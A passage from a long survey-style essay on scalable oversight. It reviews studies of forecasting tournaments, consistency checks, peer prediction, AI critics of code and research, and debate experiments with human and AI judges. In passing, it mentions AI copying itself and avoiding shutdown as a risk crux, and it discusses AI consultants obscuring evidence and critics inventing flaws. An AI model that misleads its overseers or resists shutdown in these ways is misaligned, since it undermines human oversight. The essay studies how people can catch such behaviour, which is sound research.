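The November paper moves its causal test to a simulated epidemic. Models read a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 people and forecast new infections if 25, 50 or 90 percent of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and the generally more capable models tended to do better. But that baseline was easy to beat, and when the models forecast the same outbreaks without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 did better than textbook epidemic equations applied to the same report.

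Lee and colleagues found that models made the same error in a simulation and on real data, setting their 75th-percentile forecasts too low. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded those forecasts 56 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from calibrated forecasts. For historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead, the figure was 82 percent. Whether training in simulations would improve real forecasts is untested. A simulator can also only score forecasts about its own world, so someone who used this method to compare two child-poverty policies would first have to decide that the simulated families behaved enough like real ones.

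### Forecasts that resolve too late

Some questions have outcomes that would come too late for anybody to wait for. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were superforecasters and others specialists in those risks. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

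Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk*, report that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. Four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The researchers suggest that people may search for evidence that confirms their view when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them.

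By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 percent. An AI did so in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong on that question, but the overall record gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of the chance of extinction.

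Near-term accuracy is a weak reason to favour one side of a long-run dispute. It helps only if the two sides expect different things in the near term and forecasting skill carries over to the long run. The second assumption may be particularly unsafe in forecasting AI. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one. One miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance do happen, but a run of misses in the same direction by people who forecast everything else well is harder to attribute to chance.

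In a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, which left the worried group's estimate more than 160 times as high.

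The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved sooner and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Much of their dispute seemed to be about speed, since the worried group put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent.

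So argument did clarify what they disagreed about, which is worth something to an overseer who has to decide between them. It didn't make the sides agree, and nothing due to happen soon would. (Neither project is a fair test of debate as a way to inform a judge, because the participants were judging their own case.)

### Grading without an outcome

Even without an outcome, researchers can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives both the Democrat and the Republican a 60 percent chance of winning an election. A trader could sell the model two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrat wins and the other paying $1 if the Republican wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) use the size of this guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent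 forecasts are. They found that more consistent models also tended to get better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

Consistency checks suit AI models better than people. A researcher can ask a model how likely a policy is to succeed and then, in a fresh conversation, how likely it is to fail. The model can't adjust its second answer to match the first, because the new conversation doesn't include it. The checks also work on questions about 2100. But they can show only that at least one answer in a set is wrong, not which one, and a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be far from the truth. The sceptic at 0.12 percent and the worrier at 20 percent could both pass every check. A model trained to pass the checks might also become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

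Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed putting skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth. On questions that resolved, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes.

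Reciprocal scoring can expose carelessness and wishful thinking, since either will make a forecaster miss the other group's median. It can also show that people misjudge their opponents. In the persuasion tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. But reciprocal scoring penalises anyone who knows better than the group. If a surgeon has seen an unpublished trial that puts the chance of improvement at 30 percent, but she expects everyone else to say 10, she will score best by saying 10. An honest debater in the caffeine example similarly has to predict the raters' misconceptions.

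Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), can be used for reviews as well as forecasts. The scoring system converts each reviewer's verdict into a forecast of what another reviewer will say. Suppose a piece of advice is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and two reviewers each form the right impression 80 percent of the time, independently. If the first has a good impression, there is a 68 percent chance that the second does too. The system therefore converts a report of "good" from the first reviewer into a 68 percent forecast that the second will say "good", and a report of "bad" into a 32 percent forecast.

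When her impression is good, her expected Brier score is 0.22 if she reports it honestly and 0.35 if she doesn't, as long as the other reviewer is honest. The system therefore rewards honesty without checking whether the advice was sound. But if both reviewers call everything good without reading it, they each get an even better score of 0.10. Later versions address this by rewarding reviewers only for agreeing more on the same item than they do across different items, much as kappa corrects for chance.

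Peer prediction can catch a reviewer who is lazy or lying, but not a bias that both reviewers share. If both judge advice by how polished it sounds, peer prediction will reward them for reporting polish accurately. So neither peer prediction nor reciprocal scoring can replace scoring against outcomes on hard-to-supervise tasks, though they could still make human raters more careful.

### Predicting which research will work

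Research is a good place to compare judgment with outcomes, because scientists judge which ideas are promising and then run some of the experiments. DellaVigna and Pope, in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort on a typing task. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Seniority and citations didn't identify the better forecasters, so the credentials in Goldman's list may not help a novice find them.

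Scientists can also be good at judging published work. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and before the results came in, other researchers traded bets on which would replicate. The traders expected about 63 percent to replicate on average, and 13 of the 21 (62 percent) did. They were fairly good at predicting which ones, so agreement among experts was informative here. The original papers had already passed peer review, so the traders had noticed something that the reviewers missed or ignored.

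AI models have done better than experts in some tests of this kind. Luo and colleagues (2024) gave neuroscientists and language models two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81 percent of the time and the experts 63 percent. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested predictions of which of two ideas for improving AI would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a model they had trained for the task was right 64 percent of the time and experts 49 percent, which is about chance. General-purpose models also did no better than chance.

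These tests include only ideas that somebody chose to carry out and write up, but an overseer usually has to judge proposals before that happens. In a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), experienced researchers reviewed ideas for language-processing projects without knowing who had written them, and rated an AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Taken alone, the ratings suggested that the AI was already the better source of ideas.

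The three then tested those ratings in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either the AI or a human expert, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing which ideas came from the AI. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

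A benchmark such as Anthropic's TASTE, which takes its answer key from researchers' preferences between proposals, would have counted the first set of ratings as correct. The second set is a better key because those reviewers could see whether the idea had worked, but the ratings are still expert opinions, and 43 projects is a small sample. Producing those ratings also took more than 4,300 hours of researchers' time, so a laboratory whose AI proposes hundreds of ideas a week could check only a few of them this way.

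## What explanations and critiques do for a reviewer

Scoring a forecast means waiting for the outcome, and testing a research idea can take a hundred hours of work. A reviewer who has to accept or reject an AI's answer today can't wait for those results. She usually has the AI's own explanation, and she can ask a second AI for a critique. Either may help her catch a mistake she would have missed, or may make her more confident without making her more accurate.

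### Explanations that satisfy

People tend to overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard demonstration, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then to write out step by step how four of them worked. People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

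This suggests that people may be worse at noticing gaps in their understanding of explanations than gaps in their knowledge of facts. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia usually finds out as soon as she tries to name it, but she may think she understands a zipper until she has to explain what the slider does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make the problem worse, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or a chatbot. After reading an AI's account of why a shop's sales fell, a reviewer can test her understanding by putting the account away, writing down each step from cause to effect, and asking about the steps she can't fill in.

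Irrelevant detail can also hide a gap in an explanation. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked experts and two groups of non-experts to rate explanations of psychological findings. The good explanations gave a mechanism, and the bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions of each also mentioned neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the non-experts found explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a later experiment in which people compared a good and a bad explanation directly. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

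So the non-experts could tell a mechanism from a restatement until something distracted them. A chatbot could distract them with jargon from outside neuroscience. "Sales fell because of weaker basket conversion across the customer base" sounds like a finding, but it adds very little to "Sales fell because customers bought less," which is obviously empty.

### More words, more confidence

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews research finding that people also prefer longer explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra length helps in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a question and an AI's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, so each had a known answer.

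The researchers measured how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60 percent, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 75 to 78 percent. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

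In a second experiment, each participant saw explanations whose length varied from question to question. Some were long, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, while others were short or just a nine-word statement of the answer and how sure the AI was. Participants were more confident when explanations were longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with the nine-word statement, which the researchers treat as moderate evidence of no difference.

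When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI's expressed certainty matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at estimating whether its answers were right. This match helped more than the length of the explanation did. But participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. They went along with the AI 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39 percent of the time.

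The models in this study are old, but participants' main difficulty was that they had no way to check the answers. Even when an exam question has an independent check, the person judging the answer may not be able to use it. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports one case where seeing an AI's answer and its stated confidence did improve people's accuracy, from about 62 to 70 percent, but their confidence rose about twice as much, from 69 to 85 percent.

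### Explanations that let someone check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. It matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran a maze experiment of this kind and found that explanations can reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers. Fok and Weld attribute such results to explanations making the answers easier to check.

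They also compiled 29 comparisons from earlier experiments and asked whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 24 of the comparisons, the explanation didn't make the answer checkable. Usually it showed which words or features had influenced the AI. People working with the AI beat both in three of those 24, but in those three they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the other five comparisons, the explanation did make the answer checkable, and people working with the AI beat both in all five.

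The pattern is very consistent, but Fok and Weld devised the theory to explain these studies and decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking. Some of those decisions look debatable. For example, they count written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for logic puzzles. The pattern would be stronger evidence if someone had classified the explanations before seeing the results.

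Two explanations can have the same format even though only one lets a reviewer check the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm Einstein's birthplace. But highlighted praise from the start of a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

Checkable explanations can make even a bad AI useful. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person classifies images correctly 80 percent of the time and an AI only 10 percent, but the AI's explanations always let her tell whether it is right. She can accept its answer when it is right and classify the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82 percent.

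A recommendation is harder to check than a path through a maze because it compares options. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which is nearest. They think drawing the path to its chosen exit probably wouldn't help much, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Like the single path, most AI advice gives reasons for the recommended option and little about the others. Even with all three paths, a person would have to trust that each was the shortest to its exit.

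Fok and Weld connect their argument to older research on groups. A group may need only one member with the right answer to solve a puzzle like Sudoku, because that member can demonstrate it to the rest. Psychologists contrast such puzzles with "judgmental" tasks, which involve evaluative or aesthetic judgments. Nobody can demonstrate the answer to those, so the group can only try to reach a consensus. Fok and Weld also count predicting whether a defendant will reoffend as judgmental, although that prediction can be scored after the judge has decided.

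Having a source to check doesn't always prevent overconfidence either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using retrieved passages, AI explanations or both. When they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was higher with retrieved passages than with explanations alone. Seeing a source may reassure people even when they misread it.

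### What a model notices and what it can put into words

An explanation comes from the AI that gave the answer, which may have learned to make its answers look good. A critic's job is to find what is wrong with them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked whether a model can tell people about all the flaws it is able to detect. They trained the same models to write answers, to judge whether an answer had a flaw, and to describe a flaw in words, and then compared these abilities in three steps:

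1. **Generating.** The model writes one answer. Its average quality is the baseline.
2. **Detecting.** The model writes two answers and keeps the one it judges less likely to be flawed.
3. **Critiquing.** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person rates how valid and serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious criticism wins.

All three results are percentages of comparisons won against an ordinary answer. The baseline wins 50 percent by definition. A perfect choice between two answers would win 75 percent, because half the time the ordinary answer is already the better of the two, and the resulting tie counts as half a win.

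Detecting and critiquing both beat the baseline except when a model couldn't do the task at all. Whether detecting beat critiquing depended on the task. (For the artificial tasks, a program took the person's place.)

| Task | What a critique has to name | Which worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiquing |
| Reading-comprehension questions | A wrong answer and the right one | Critiquing |
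| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | A condition that the answer breaks | Detecting |
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A flaw in the summary | Detecting |

Critiquing had a built-in advantage because a model could guess at a flaw and rely on the checker to reject the guess if it was wrong. No one corrected the judgments it made without writing a critique. Saunders and colleagues regard this advantage as a real benefit of involving a person, and it depends on the person being able to check the critique.

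The logical conditions are a useful exception. Anyone can check whether an answer breaks a named condition, yet the models detected more bad answers than their critiques exposed. A critique can therefore be easy to check and still hard for a model to produce. As models became more capable, the gap between detecting and critiquing flaws in summaries stayed about the same. But part of that gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws, because a model might recognise a careless contractor's writing style and mark the summary down without finding anything wrong in it.

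Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Contractors reviewed summaries either alone or with eight critiques from the model. When the model had written the summary, they found something to criticise 54 percent of the time alone and 78 percent with help. Because they might have been accepting bad criticisms, the researchers had other contractors write summaries with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent with help. The share of their criticisms that the summaries' writers considered valid was nearly the same, at 73 percent alone and 71 percent with help.

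The critiques therefore helped reviewers, though reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Some flaws were much easier to confirm than others. One critique corrected a misleading summary in which Israeli soldiers had taken a girl's mother rather than her father, and a reviewer can check that by reading the story. Other critiques were comments like "The answer could give more detail", which a reviewer can only agree or disagree with. Critiques help most when they are easier to judge than the work they criticise, but these were no easier when measured by how often contractors agreed. Contractors agreed about which of two critiques was better only about 75 percent of the time, no more often than they agreed about the summaries.

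### Code critics and invented bugs

Code gives a critic more to point to. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. In one example, a program should open files only inside a folder called "safedir", so it checks how the file's path begins. The critic warns that a folder with a similar name could pass this check. A reviewer who would never have thought of this can test it by creating a folder called "safedir2" and running the program.

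A critique like this can also alert reviewers to problems they don't know about. Saunders and colleagues note that if nobody knows about a common security hole, raters will approve code that contains it, and a model trained on their ratings won't learn to avoid it. A critic could still point out the hole, and a person could then confirm it.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. The AI caught more bugs than the humans did, but it also invented more and raised more trivial complaints. The more claims a critique contained, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and a false one. People who edited the AI's critiques caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and invented fewer.

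The critic also reviewed training examples that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it claimed to find a problem, a second contractor agreed that the problem was serious 24 percent of the time. Without a critique, second contractors gave such examples similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24 percent covers only the examples where it claimed to find a problem. For answers that don't involve code, it is also harder to know whether the second contractor had confirmed a flaw or been wrongly persuaded that there was one.

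Training the critic depended heavily on known flaws. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code, so when they later compared critiques, they knew which bugs a good critique should identify. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good. A company could likewise plant a wrong figure in a policy report, but to plant a wrong priority it would first have to decide which priorities are right.

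### Critiques of research and other open-ended work

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call a field "witness-admitting" if a wrong answer contains an error that someone can verify from a small excerpt, such as a bad step in a proof. They had eight AI models set one another mathematics questions and criticise the answers. When AI judges disagreed about an objection, people decided it. An answer counted as correct if no critic could show an error. The models' rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the people, which suggests that ruling on a specific objection takes much less skill than solving the problem.

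An objection that holds up shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer may survive criticism only because its critics were weak. Marro and colleagues list subjective evaluation among the fields that lack this structure.

Research papers fall somewhere in between. A reader can look up whether a paper reports a control experiment, but whether it needed one is often a judgment. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) introduces a system in which five AI critics look for different kinds of weakness, another AI defends the paper, and a final review filters the objections. Its answer key lists 1,905 weaknesses that 414 papers hadn't acknowledged but that peer reviewers or later authors had pointed out. The system's top ten objections covered 36.1 percent of the listed weaknesses, and 40.3 percent of its objections matched one. For a single AI critic, the figures were 32.6 and 22.5 percent.

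The more elaborate system produced far fewer objections that matched nothing on the list, but the unmatched ones that remain are hard to evaluate. They could be wrong, or they could identify real flaws that every human reader missed. An AI judge also decided what counted as a match. These scores mainly measure agreement with human critics, much as Anthropic's TASTE measures agreement with human taste.

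A reviewer can also reject a bad answer for a bad reason, and a score based only on her verdict would count that as success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a collection in which experts marked where each flawed answer goes wrong. It covers medicine, law, surgery, science, mathematics and code, among other subjects. Researchers can therefore test separately whether a critic rejects the answer and whether it names the real error. But the main evaluations use only samples that experts marked as reliable, which in medicine were 222 of 319. This filtering makes the answer key more reliable but removes some of the ambiguity that makes real advice hard to judge.

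False objections do much more damage when a reviewer can't check them. Suppose 20 out of 100 reports have a serious flaw. A critic objects to 16 of those 20, but also to 24 of the 80 sound reports. A reviewer who can check every objection rejects the 16 bad reports and accepts the rest, so she is right about 96 of the 100. A reviewer who can't check, and rejects every report the critic objects to, is right about only 72. If she ignored the critic and accepted every report, she would be right about 80.

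### Three objections to one recommendation

The paragraph below is an invented example of what an AI might write for a city council:

> The city should make its buses free for everyone under 19. In last year's trial on routes 4 and 9, monthly trips by under-19s rose from 50,000 to 60,000, an increase of 40 percent. Free fares clearly encourage teenagers to travel. The scheme would cost £2 million a year that would otherwise go on road repairs, but getting young people to school and work matters more than smoother roads.

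A second AI might raise three objections:

- The increase was 20 percent, not 40.
- Route 5, which runs alongside route 9 and still charged fares, lost 6,000 monthly trips by under-19s during the trial.
- Road repairs should come first, because everyone depends on the roads.

The reviewer can confirm the mistake in the percentage with a calculator. She can look up the route 5 figures in the bus company's records, and if they are right, many of the teenagers probably switched buses. The real increase may then be closer to 4,000 trips than 10,000. She can check both the percentage and the figures without expertise in transport and without trusting the second AI.

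The objection about roads is a rival judgment. It may still be useful to her, because it points out a choice that the first AI made in half a sentence. But she couldn't look up whether roads matter more than teenagers' bus trips, and a third AI would only add another opinion. The council may be the right body to decide, since it answers to the people who use the roads and the buses.

The two kinds of objection also overlap. Even after the reviewer has confirmed that the trial produced only 4,000 extra trips a month, someone has to judge whether that is still worth £2 million a year. The second AI could also support its case for roads by claiming that potholes caused 30 injuries last year, which the reviewer could check. But checking may lead to further questions. Saunders and colleagues warn that evaluating an answer about how to solve climate change could raise complex economic questions,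 which might in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

A reviewer can ask a critic to back every objection with a record, calculation or test, which would make invented flaws much easier to catch. But if she accepts only objections backed this way, the critic will correct the percentage and the trip count and leave out the roads, even though the roads may be the best reason to reject the scheme.

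## Debate experiments with human and AI judges

The first experiment to show a clear benefit from debate used human debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story, and they could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges gave the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, where one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Consultants caused about half of the mistakes in consultancies by obscuring the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 was the debater or consultant, judges did equally well under both protocols. In a later study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads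 to More Truthful Answers*, debates between AI models also helped on the same kind of question, with human judges reaching up to 88 percent accuracy.

When a judge can't see the text, a good quotation from it can help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. AI models played every role across nine tasks, usually with a weaker model as judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But where no text was hidden, judges did only slightly better after a debate than when they answered the question alone, and sometimes no better.

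### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which people are more likely to have strong views than on a story they haven't read. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Experts had already checked each claim against journal articles. Of the 68 judges, half accepted mainstream science about the pandemic and half were sceptical of it. Judges first said whether a claim was true or false, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again.

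Debate raised the share of right answers from 63 to 70 percent, while consultancy left it at about 60 percent. Mainstream judges were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were only 5 points more accurate, and the 5-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects.

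Debate had an advantage among the mainstream judges because they gave up right answers less often. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 percent of debate sessions, compared with 23 percent of consultancy sessions. Under both protocols, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15 percent of sessions. Debate also did no better than consultancy with judges, of either kind, who had started out confident and wrong. A third of them changed their minds after a debate and 42 percent after a consultancy, although that gap could be chance too.

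Judges were overconfident after both protocols. Their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.335 after consultancy, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. After debate the score was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

### Advisers who are usually right

Asking one chatbot for advice is a kind of consultancy, as Zhang and colleagues also note, but chatbots aren't usually wrong half the time, which affects how consultancy compares with debate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in 84 percent of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. If they reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 90 percent of the time, they would be right about 79 percent of the time, compared with the 70 percent they managed with debate. The two protocols would do equally well with a consultant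 that was right about 70 percent of the time.

This doesn't make consultancy a good way to oversee an AI. A judge who accepted everything the consultant told her would do even better, at 90 percent, but would never catch a mistake. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use a similar example to argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They would measure how much more a judge believes an AI that argues for the truth than one that argues for a falsehood, because that gap would reward an AI for honesty in training. They tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, giving a calculator to some of the arguing models but never to the judge. Debate produced the largest gap, and consultancy did worse than having the judge ignore the AI.

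Recchia and colleagues studied how people use advice from an AI that is usually right. In the larger of their two experiments, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually, but not always, correct. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without chatbots. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

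GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. The people with the list were right on 73 percent and the people without it on 74 percent, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, they did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The same was true of a later group who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer.

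One Lojban question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's answer gave a meaning for each part of the sentence before choosing a translation. A reader could look up several of those meanings, find them correct, and trust the conclusion more each time, even if the answer depended on a different word. Recchia and colleagues suspect that something like this happened across the experiment. If so, a long answer with many correct details may be harder to reject than a short one, even for someone checking it seriously.

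Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were also right 73 percent of the time. Two of the ten beat all 106 people who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show that the answers did any harm, but their results suggest that a good researcher could answer the questions.

The smaller experiment is closer to debate. In it, 192 people chatted with an AI model about similar questions, and half of them first read arguments that the AI had written for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no reliable difference to overall accuracy, but it was associated with better performance on the quarter of questions where the AI's own answer was wrong. That comparison wasn't in the original plan, so it needs repeating, but the cases where the AI is wrong matter most for oversight.

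Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study in which people chatting with a model had done better than either the people or the model alone. They think that on the factual questions, people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This works only as long as people know things the model doesn't. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues add that their own disappointing results apply to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

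### When an AI judge can use a critic

Companies already use AI models to rate other models' answers, so it also matters whether debate helps an AI judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without assigning anyone a side to defend. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In debates, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

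Elasky and colleagues rated judges by averaging two scores, one for identifying right solutions and one for identifying wrong ones, rather than using accuracy. Accuracy would be misleading because most solutions to some of the problems were right. If 60 out of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100, the judge is 60 percent accurate but has caught none of the wrong ones. The same judge's averaged score is about 38 out of 100.

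Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong model and judge, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no measurable difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairings differed from the others in having a critic that was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Researchers reviewed the judges' correct verdicts and found that judges in the successful pairings had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the share of correct verdicts reached this way fell from 67–82 percent in consultancies to 16–31 percent once a critic had commented.

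Letting the two sides reply to each other rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first comment reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time as judges who saw the full debate. So a single critique may be enough when there is a mistake that the judge can confirm. Replies might matter more for longer arguments, but these tasks couldn't test that.

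Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairings and they looked for it after seeing which ones worked. They hope debate could also break open-ended work, such as designing an experiment, into smaller claims that a judge can evaluate, but they haven't tested this.

Their two conditions would be hard to meet for advice. They recommend finding out before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, but nobody has a list of the wrong answers to a request for advice. The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In the example of free bus fares, the judge could check the percentage but not the priority of road repairs.

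### People and AI models judging the same debates

The largest of these studies is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and nuclear fusion, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Across five conditions, 507 human participants each judged one pair before and after reading a debate or taking part in a consultancy. AI models judged the same material.

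| Judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so even changing some answers at random would have helped. They finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

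Most of the AI judges already knew a lot about these technologies, so they had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues think debate may help mainly by giving judges information they lack, which would fit the earlier results with hidden texts. They also instructed models to start from either a true or a false general belief about the technology, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 percent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but made no reliable difference to three other leading models. Without such instructions, Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, became much less accurate after debates, which may be because a weak judge can't follow the argument.

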